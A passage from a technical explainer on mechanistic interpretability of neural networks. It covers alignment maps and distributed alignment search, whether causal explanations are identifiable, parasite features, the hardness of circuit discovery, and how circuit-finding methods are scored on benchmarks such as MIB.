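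An alignment map is the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. In distributed alignment search, the map consists of a rotation and a choice of coordinates, and training finds the rotation. Researchers propose an algorithm, choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets. They then take many pairs of base and source inputs and use the algorithm to compute the right answer when one or more variables in the base run take their values from the source run. A training program makes each swap in the network's rotated coordinates, rotates back, and lets the rest of the network run. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their values from the base run. The program adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations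 from causal interventions on neural networks* describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first decide what the algorithm is and then search for where the network might carry it out. They can only find a match for an algorithm that someone has thought of.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For one variable and n inputs, it is

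(1/n²) Σ [the network's answer on b after a swap from s = the algorithm's answer on b after the same swap],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The network for "p and q" has four inputs and so 16 pairs. Copying the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer in all 16, for a score of 1. Copying the first hidden unit gives it in 15, for a score of 0.94, although that unit doesn't stand for p.

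The wrong alignment scores so well because most swaps don't test it. The algorithm answers "false" after 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75. A high score therefore means little without a baseline. The example also illustrates the Stanford AI Lab post's point that a network can do a task perfectly without reaching perfect interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that does the same task.

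### A relation or two words

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained a small network on the task with two pairs, using random vectors as the objects, and tested it on new vectors. For the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first hidden layer. Alignments that assigned whole neurons to each variable reached at most 0.73. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step scored about 0.5 in that layer, no better than chance. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation.

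They then fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". They proposed an algorithm with one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". The search again found a perfect match, in layer 9.

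But when they divided the coordinates for the second variable further, they could separate them into one part for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT was carrying the two words forward, and later layers could compute the relation between them. Swapping both words together has the same effect as swapping their relation, so the original test couldn't distinguish storing the words from storing the relation. In the same way, the program that only stores a list of bits can be mistaken for one that keeps a tally.

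When the researchers looked for the identity of the first object in the coordinates for B₁ in the equality network, accuracy stayed at about 0.5. That network seems to have computed whether the objects were the same and kept only the result. So researchers who find a perfect match between an algorithm and a network still need to check whether the variable holds more detail than its name suggests.

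### Price ranges in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. This version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt gave Alpaca the price of an item and told it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The team compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

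| What the algorithm computes before answering | Best interchange intervention accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the price | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself, as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

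Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against both bounds. The results appear around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and the network later copies them to the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. The two algorithms at the top of the table are compatible, because the first checks the upper bound in its final step and the second stores the result of that check in a separate variable.

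The rotation contains 16.8 million numbers, so training it might have created the match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found that the search could raise the score even on networks with random weights, when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In a randomly initialised network of Alpaca's size, the search reached a score of 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. That alignment scored 0 on every test with changed prompts.

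The alignments in Alpaca held up much better. One trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51, without further training. With the algorithm that checks both bounds, the score was 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These tests are better evidence than the original scores, because a rotation that relied only on accidental features of the training prompts would probably not have transferred.

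The low scores for the other two algorithms are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues searched seven of the 32 layers, at the tokens from the price onwards and at one control position just before it. The midpoint and the range depend only on the two bounds, which come earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could have stored either value at earlier tokens that they didn't search. They acknowledge more generally that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is missing, since a rotation can't isolate a variable that the network stores in a strongly nonlinear way.

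Alpaca's own mistakes also limit the scores, because all four algorithms always give the right answer. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the algorithm with both checks still predicted the result of a swap with an accuracy of up to 0.71. The team suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer. They had also limited the width of the ranges to between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made too many errors on others. A program that compares the price with each bound would do equally well on a range one dollar wide. The algorithm gives no reason to expect Alpaca's errors, though they may come from some other step, such as reading the digits.

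### What a good match supports

A score of 0.90 means that someone who knows only the algorithm and the alignment can predict the answer after about nine in ten of the tested swaps. Neither a probe nor a patch that merely changes many answers would show this, because the patch might change them in the wrong cases. The match also supports some what-if claims in the algorithm's terms. For example, if Alpaca had represented a price as below the lower bound, it would probably have answered "no".

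The algorithm treats each check as a single step, so the match doesn't explain how Alpaca compares 3.50 with 1.30. Wu and colleagues say that even a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure in the model, but perhaps not the only one. Such a score would also depend on which alignment maps the researchers allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, almost any network can match any algorithm.

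Geiger, Harding and Icard regard a match as necessary for saying that a network implements an algorithm, but they argue that a good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how models would handle variations on familiar tasks, such as the price question with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used.

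## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

A perfect match shows that an algorithm is one correct description of a network, but another algorithm might match just as well, or the same algorithm might match somewhere else in the network. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits it and no other, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. For example, they might ignore whether a neuron's activity stands for "both inputs are 1" or its silence stands for "at least one input is 0". The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

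In the earlier cases of underspecification, researchers had only outputs or recordings. Here they have all the weights and can change any activation, so missing data can't explain the ambiguity.

### Counting explanations for XOR

XOR is the parity of two bits, so it is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. One can compute it with a network of four hidden units:

- u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1)
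- p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a)

The output is y = ½u − v + ½p + ½q, and the network answers 1 if y is above 0.25.

| a, b | u | v | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter sets p and q to zero, y drops from 1 to 0.5 on the two middle rows, but every answer is still right. The remaining circuit computes "a or b, but not both". If she sets u and v to zero instead, the answers are still right, but the circuit computes "a without b, or b without a". Six of the 16 possible sets of hidden units give the right answers on their own, and four of those six are one of these two pairs plus spare units.

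In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues did this kind of count on a tiny network trained on XOR, small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They first searched for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and found 85. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading. Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from just two candidate algorithms, and found 159 places in the network where one of them matched with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

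The counts grew when the team made the network wider, and fell when they trained one network on several tasks at once. Both results make sense, because widening a network adds spare neurons and training it on more tasks uses them up.

It's hard to know how far these numbers apply to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a variable with two values can show only 16 different patterns across them, and many candidates are bound to share the same pattern. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, which should eliminate many candidates, but it also has vastly more parts to build candidates from, so nobody can list them all. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the same kind of ambiguity in language models. Researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

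The raw counts also make the disagreement look worse than it is. The four-unit network is fully known. It has two pathways, each supplies half of y, and either half is enough. The ambiguity appears only when someone wants a shorter explanation than this.

### A map for every algorithm

Causal abstraction tests more than whether a circuit gives the right answers, since the algorithm also has to predict what happens after swaps. Sutter and colleagues asked how much this rules out if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that five conditions hold:

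- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by some setting of the activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

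The second condition matters most for the XOR example. Suppose the network had only the units u and v. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same activations, and no map could find a variable for "a without b". A swap from either input into a run on (0, 0) would have the same effect, but under the algorithm only the swap from (1, 0) should change the answer. Interventions would therefore conclusively rule out that algorithm. They can't rule out algorithms this way in transformers, at least at the start of training, because Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

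In the proof, the map does the computing. Suppose the experimenter wants to find the algorithm's only variable, B, in some layer. She maps the layer's activations on input 2 to the pair (2, 2), those on input 3 to (3, 3), and so on. Each half of the pair identifies the input, so she can compute B from the first half, whatever B is. Swapping B from input 3 into the run on input 2 gives (3, 2).

No input produces that pair, so she can choose which activations it stands for. She works out what the algorithm would answer with B from input 3 and everything else from input 2. Then she picks some unused activations that make the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist, and she can't run out because activations are real numbers, which far outnumber the pairs. Every swap then gives the algorithm's answer. This has the same flaw as Chalmers's example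 of the program that stores a list of bits, because in both cases the translator does the computing.

### Perfect scores on random networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They first studied a small three-layer network on the task of judging whether two pairs are alike. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons matched the network nearly perfectly in every layer, but with linear maps it matched much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Where the network appeared to carry out the algorithm therefore depended on the kind of map. Even when the small network had random weights, the most complex maps reached an accuracy of over 80%.

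Sutter and colleagues then turned to the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But before training, with random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, also matched it, though less accurately. They suspect that late in training the activations of very small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the needed information.

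These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A random network can't strictly match the algorithm, because a match requires the two to agree on ordinary inputs as well as after swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect this failure because it measures only the answers after swaps. A score above the network's own accuracy therefore suggests that some of the ability to do the task comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found such scores even with linear maps. Reporting both accuracies would reveal the problem in random networks, but it wouldn't help in the case the theorem covers, where the network solves the task and the only doubt is how.

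The complexity of the map did carry some information. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every step of the 410-million-parameter model's training, including step 0, even though the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Maps of one or two layers reached near-perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

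Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the linear maps were right, though they find the conclusion tempting. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A match means nothing unless researchers limit the map, but to choose a limit they have to assume in advance how networks store things, which is part of what they wanted to find out. They may also miss any variable that the network stores in a form the limit excludes. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe may be, and never settled it.

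### Keeping the maps linear

Most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, usually rotations. One reason, according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, is that if a linear map can extract information, later layers can probably extract it easily too. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

In one example from smaller networks, a group trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. Two copies of a symbol at different positions lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. Other cases are less clear. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle.

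Linear maps may miss some things, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can also find things that aren't there. Its example is an incorrect grammar rule in which a singular masculine subject takes "is" and a singular feminine subject takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule.

Suppose, though, that two numbers in a layer represent the subject of a sentence. The first is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" when the second number is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), and the model correctly continues both with "is". A researcher then takes the part of the man's activation that lies along the diagonal (1, 1), which is (−1.5, −1.5), and replaces it with the same part of the woman's, which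 is (0.5, 0.5). This changes the man's activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are".

The model never uses gender to choose the verb, although the swap makes it appear to. The diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the sentences with an unrelated direction that controls the verb, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described, but it can be harder to spot. In their example, the patch activated a unit that is always 0 on real inputs, whereas here the second number ends up at 1, its normal value for a plural subject.

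A rotation can do this only to a limited extent. If the two directions are at right angles and the swap covers one coordinate, at most half of the difference in gender can pass into the other number. (With −1 and 1 for gender, the example above would only just reach 0.) A linear map that can also stretch has no such limit, so the theorem in *Parasite Features* needs only fairly mild conditions for general linear maps but stricter ones for rotations.

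The team looked for parasite features with maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear map to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The case of addition is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find the variable. Using slightly richer maps, the team found something that passed the test. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The team acknowledges that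 backup components might have hidden a larger effect.

They also mapped how the answer changes across the two dimensions. For subject-verb agreement, an ordinary feature, sentences with plural subjects lay in the region where the model writes plural verbs. For the carry, the direction that separated the sums was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, and the sums all lay in a region where the answer didn't change. This check seems useful and takes little effort. They could also use the separating direction to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no real carry would do.

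The gender rule fails a simpler check, since the model doesn't write "are" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. The algorithm for carrying passes this check because it gets the sums right. *Parasite Features* therefore doesn't refute results obtained with rotations, such as those on Alpaca, but it shows that using a linear map doesn't rule out parasites. We also don't know how many published variables are parasites.

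### Demanding success on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem and don't try to avoid its conclusion by restricting the maps. They compare it with Putnam's argument about rocks. In their view, a network may well implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, and each map even gives someone a way to control the network in terms of the corresponding algorithm. But they deny that every such implementation provides a good explanation.

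Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the two-pair task that compares the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It never compares the second pair by itself. But the result of that comparison follows from the first comparison and the final answer, so a translation can supply it, and the circuit then counts as making both comparisons. They allow this as an implementation. They think we are reluctant to say that the circuit "really" makes both comparisons because we expect an explanation to predict what happens in new cases.

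Suppose a child passes the task with shapes and faces. If she does it by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails with the arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. We can test an explanation of a network the same way, by giving the network unfamiliar inputs or training it further.

There is some evidence that this demand works. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps for the indirect object task on names that weren't in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The alignments in Alpaca, by contrast, had transferred to new price ranges and new wording.

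But a weak version of the test isn't enough. The same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, and the parasite features also held up on test sentences the team had set aside. Researchers therefore have to say which new inputs they mean, because "it generalises" could describe almost any of these results.

The demand also works only in practice, because people have to learn their maps from limited data. The map in the theorem covers every possible input, so if we were given that map, no test on new inputs could expose it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting, because building it takes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on the need to learn maps from data when they say that the 2025 experiments found the maps strikingly hard to learn. That seems to be true of only one algorithm, the one that stores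 the identity of the first object, which scored about 50% with every kind of map while others scored close to 100%.

### Choosing the simplest, and finding it

If several explanations fit, one could choose the simplest. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this often makes sense, because networks seem to learn compact solutions, so a short description is more likely to predict new behaviour. They would sometimes prefer a simple algorithm that fits almost perfectly to one that fits perfectly by adding an exception for a single input. With the simple algorithm, one can say that the network gets that input wrong.

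However, simplicity can be measured in at least two places, the algorithm and the map, and there is no agreed way to trade one against the other. The parasite features needed only two dimensions and a linear map. Two explanations can also be equally simple. In the four-unit XOR network, the two smallest circuits have two units each.

Even where there is a single smallest circuit, finding it may be infeasible. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to check one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid an exhaustive search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, stacks of feed-forward layers like those inside a transformer. One task they analyzed is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single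 input.

Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve one of them in time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size, thousands of other problems could also be solved that efficiently, and nobody has found such an algorithm for any of those. Some related questions about circuits belong to a class thought to be harder still. Approximation often doesn't help, and neither does keeping the network shallow. Adolfi and colleagues show the latter by proving that certain problems are W[1]-hard, which is the usual sign that the running time stays high even when some quantity, such as the number of layers, is small.

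These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that they are much easier, since current search methods often disagree with each other and return circuits that don't behave like the full network. They also found less demanding problems that can be solved efficiently. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. For a single input, removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then restoring the last one produces such a circuit, though it may include many neurons it doesn't need.

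In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Many hardness results in computer science relied on this conjecture. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The refutation mostly doesn't make circuits easier to find, because NP-hardness depends on translations between problems, and these remain valid. Whether NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms is the question of P versus NP, which is still open.

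The W[1]-hardness results are also still valid theorems, but they are now weaker evidence that these problems are intractable, because the hypothesis was a standard reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are. Its failure doesn't show that they are tractable. A method that takes less than exponential time can still be very slow. For example, one that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a network with a million neurons.

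### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough for people who want to predict or control a network, but those who want to feel that they understand it may need stricter criteria, or several independent kinds of check that all support the same explanation.

This tolerance is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything someone wants to know. In Alpaca, the algorithm with one price check and the algorithm with two describe the same process in more and less detail. It's less reasonable when the explanations conflict, as they do in the four-unit network. On the input (1, 0), "a or b, but not both" implies that setting u to zero should change the answer to 0. The answer stays 1, because p still contributes 0.5. Setting p to zero instead refutes the other short explanation in the same way.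 Each short explanation describes a circuit that works in isolation, but only the longer account, with both pathways, describes the whole network and predicts both results.

The algorithms in the 2025 theorem don't conflict like this. Each comes with its own map, which specifies which activations to change when one changes B. Two algorithms can both be right about every swap they cover, and then no experiment on the network could show which to prefer. The remaining question is whether B's name is accurate. When someone says that a model "checks who the giver is", a listener will expect that to hold for names the researcher never tried, and a map that fails on new names doesn't support the claim.

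Some questions about models can be answered without identifying an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The pair scores 0 if a model's own variants are always more similar, and close to 1 if they can't detect a difference in similarity.

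They first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Models with the same program scored high against each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. Earlier research on the indirect object task had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. On that task, scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

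If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. The method still has some of the earlier difficulties. To make variants of GPT-2 or Pythia, Sun and Toneva had to rely on published circuits to identify which components don't matter. They also measure resemblance by how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. A few pairs, including Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than expected, and they don't know why.

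## How are interpretability methods tested?

Sun and Toneva could check their method of comparing models because they had written six of the programs themselves. Nobody wrote the program inside GPT-2 or Llama, so researchers have no known correct description to compare theirs with. Instead, they measure how much of the model's behaviour their description reproduces, or test their method on a network whose workings they know. They also check whether a random network or a different sample of prompts gives the same result.

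### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation it describes, by some stated measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the following measure for circuits. Let m be a score on the task, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Write m(N) for the whole network's score, m(C) for the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) for the score when everything is ablated. Then

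f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A circuit with f = 1 has the same score as the whole network, and one with f = 0 does no better than no circuit at all.

The choice of ablation can change f completely. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B, that each copy an input x, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The output is A + B, capped at 1, so either unit alone can produce a 1. If m is the average output when x is 1 minus the average output when x is 0, then m(N) = 1. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuit containing only A.

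| New value for ablated units | m(C) | m(∅) | Faithfulness of A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their average, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Their value on the opposite input | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

When B is set to 0, the output equals A, so the circuit looks perfect. When B is set to 1, the output is always 1, regardless of A. The last row uses a swap, as in activation patching, so one of the two units is always 1 and m(C) is 0. Swapping both units makes the network produce the output for the wrong input, which gives m(∅) = −1 and f = (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. All four numbers are correct, but each describes what A can do under a different condition, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation.

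A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 and still leave out relevant parts, so Wang and colleagues used two more criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small. One is completeness, which requires that removing any set K of the circuit's parts does about as much damage to the circuit C as to the whole network N. That is, |m(C without K) − m(N without K)| should be small for every K. For example, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful but far from complete, because removing A by zero ablation drops the circuit's score to 0, while the network still has B and scores 1.

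A circuit is minimal if every part matters, even if only after other parts are removed. The circuit with both A and B passes because removing A makes a difference once B is gone. It would fail a simpler test that removes one part at a time from the intact circuit, since either unit is enough on its own. Testing for completeness detects missing backups, but a full check is rarely practical, since even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form about 67 million subsets.

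### A shared benchmark

Researchers used to compare each new method with older ones on tasks and scores they chose themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides a shared set of tasks and scores. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Part of the test data is private, and for indirect object identification, this part uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

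Any single circuit depends on an arbitrary choice of size, so MIB asks each method for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the network's connections, and plots faithfulness against size. It then computes two scores:

- **CPR**, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD**, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

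If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0.5. A method whose circuits match the network at every size also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce how strongly the network favors the right answer, and a circuit without them favors it more strongly than the network does. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect object task in Gemma-2. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

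The most direct method, exact patching, swaps one connection at a time and measures the effect, but it is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. Since the real changes aren't tiny, a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. It did best on average in 2025.

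Results since then depend on which score is used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. Averaging the results of several methods gave the strongest CPR. Another team did especially well on CMD, partly by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution. Of the methods compared on faithfulness, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR and the worst CMD, and most of its lead in CPR on MIB came from circuits that overshot f = 1. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the overshoot is the same weakness of CPR shown in the example above.

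### Networks with a planted answer

The two-unit network shows that a circuit can get a perfect score and still leave out half of the mechanism. If researchers know which connections a network uses, they can check the connections a method finds against the true ones. They can get such a network by writing a program and compiling it into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr, or by training a network to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components. Sun and Toneva combined the two approaches and made 100 variants of each of six programs, with different architectures and weights, so that their results wouldn't depend on the quirks of one network.

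For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to solve the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | CMD: indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD: hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Ranking score: planted circuit |
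|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, swaps | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Exact patching scored best in GPT-2 small but did worse than random choice on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. The result shows that computing each effect exactly doesn't guarantee finding the right connections, but it doesn't show that the method's circuit in GPT-2 small is wrong, since that is a different network.

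The table also gives some evidence that the usual scoring favours certain methods. Attribution patching scores far better in GPT-2 small when it searches with swaps than with averages. But MIB also uses swaps to score the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues expected this match to help. On the planted circuit, where the score involves no ablation, averages did slightly better.

Information flow routes is the only method in the table that doesn't estimate the effects of interventions. It keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads. It beat random circuits on CMD in eight of 11 combinations of model and task, sometimes barely, and was usually well behind the gradient methods. On the planted circuit, it tied with one of the gradient methods. So recordings alone can give a rough guide to a circuit, but so far they have been less reliable than the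 gradient methods.

Tests on planted networks can reveal when a method returns the wrong parts, which faithfulness alone can't do. But they can't show that the method will work on a language model, where mechanisms may be messier and have more backups. Some researchers therefore check whether a method recovers circuits already published for real models. *IBCircuit* (2026) does this for two tasks in GPT-2 small. Its method recovers the indirect object circuit better than older methods do, but on the other task it does worse than ACDC, an older method that deletes connections whose removal has little effect. The published circuit is only an earlier team's finding, though, and if it contains unnecessary connections, a method scores lower for leaving them out.

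### Scoring the variables

MIB's other track tests methods for locating a variable, such as the continent of a city, in a model's activations. Methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. In the 2025 baselines, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. For the continent variable in Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search averaged 75% across layers, neurons 68% and sparse autoencoder features 64%.

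In the later competition, one team added nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search and raised that figure to 84%. A more flexible version scored 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself compute the variable, as flexible maps did on random networks. The benchmark can't detect this, but a check using random networks or a planted variable could.

### Comparison with null models

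A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. The random versions of BERT and Pythia had this role in the tests of probes and sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test for any method. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and on B null models, and counts how many of the null models score at least as high as the real one. If the count is k, the p-value is

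p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 null models does as well as the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test is valid with any number of null models, but having only a few limits how small the p-value can be.

Comparing a trained model with a null model whose weights are all random tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing only the layers tests whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. Randomizing a single layer, or using a checkpoint from early in training, gives a narrower comparison. Many of these comparisons take little compute even for a large model, because they need no retraining.

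This test catches methods that would find an explanation anywhere, but it can't distinguish between explanations that both depend on training. If a trained network has two identical pathways, a circuit containing either one would beat the null models equally easily. As with BERT, a poor result doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information.

### Six circuits on trial

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the idea that small subnetworks carry out a model's abilities. They wrote three strict tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

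- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence.** After the removal of the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model did.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number greater than 73.

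| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Share of x's in a list | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
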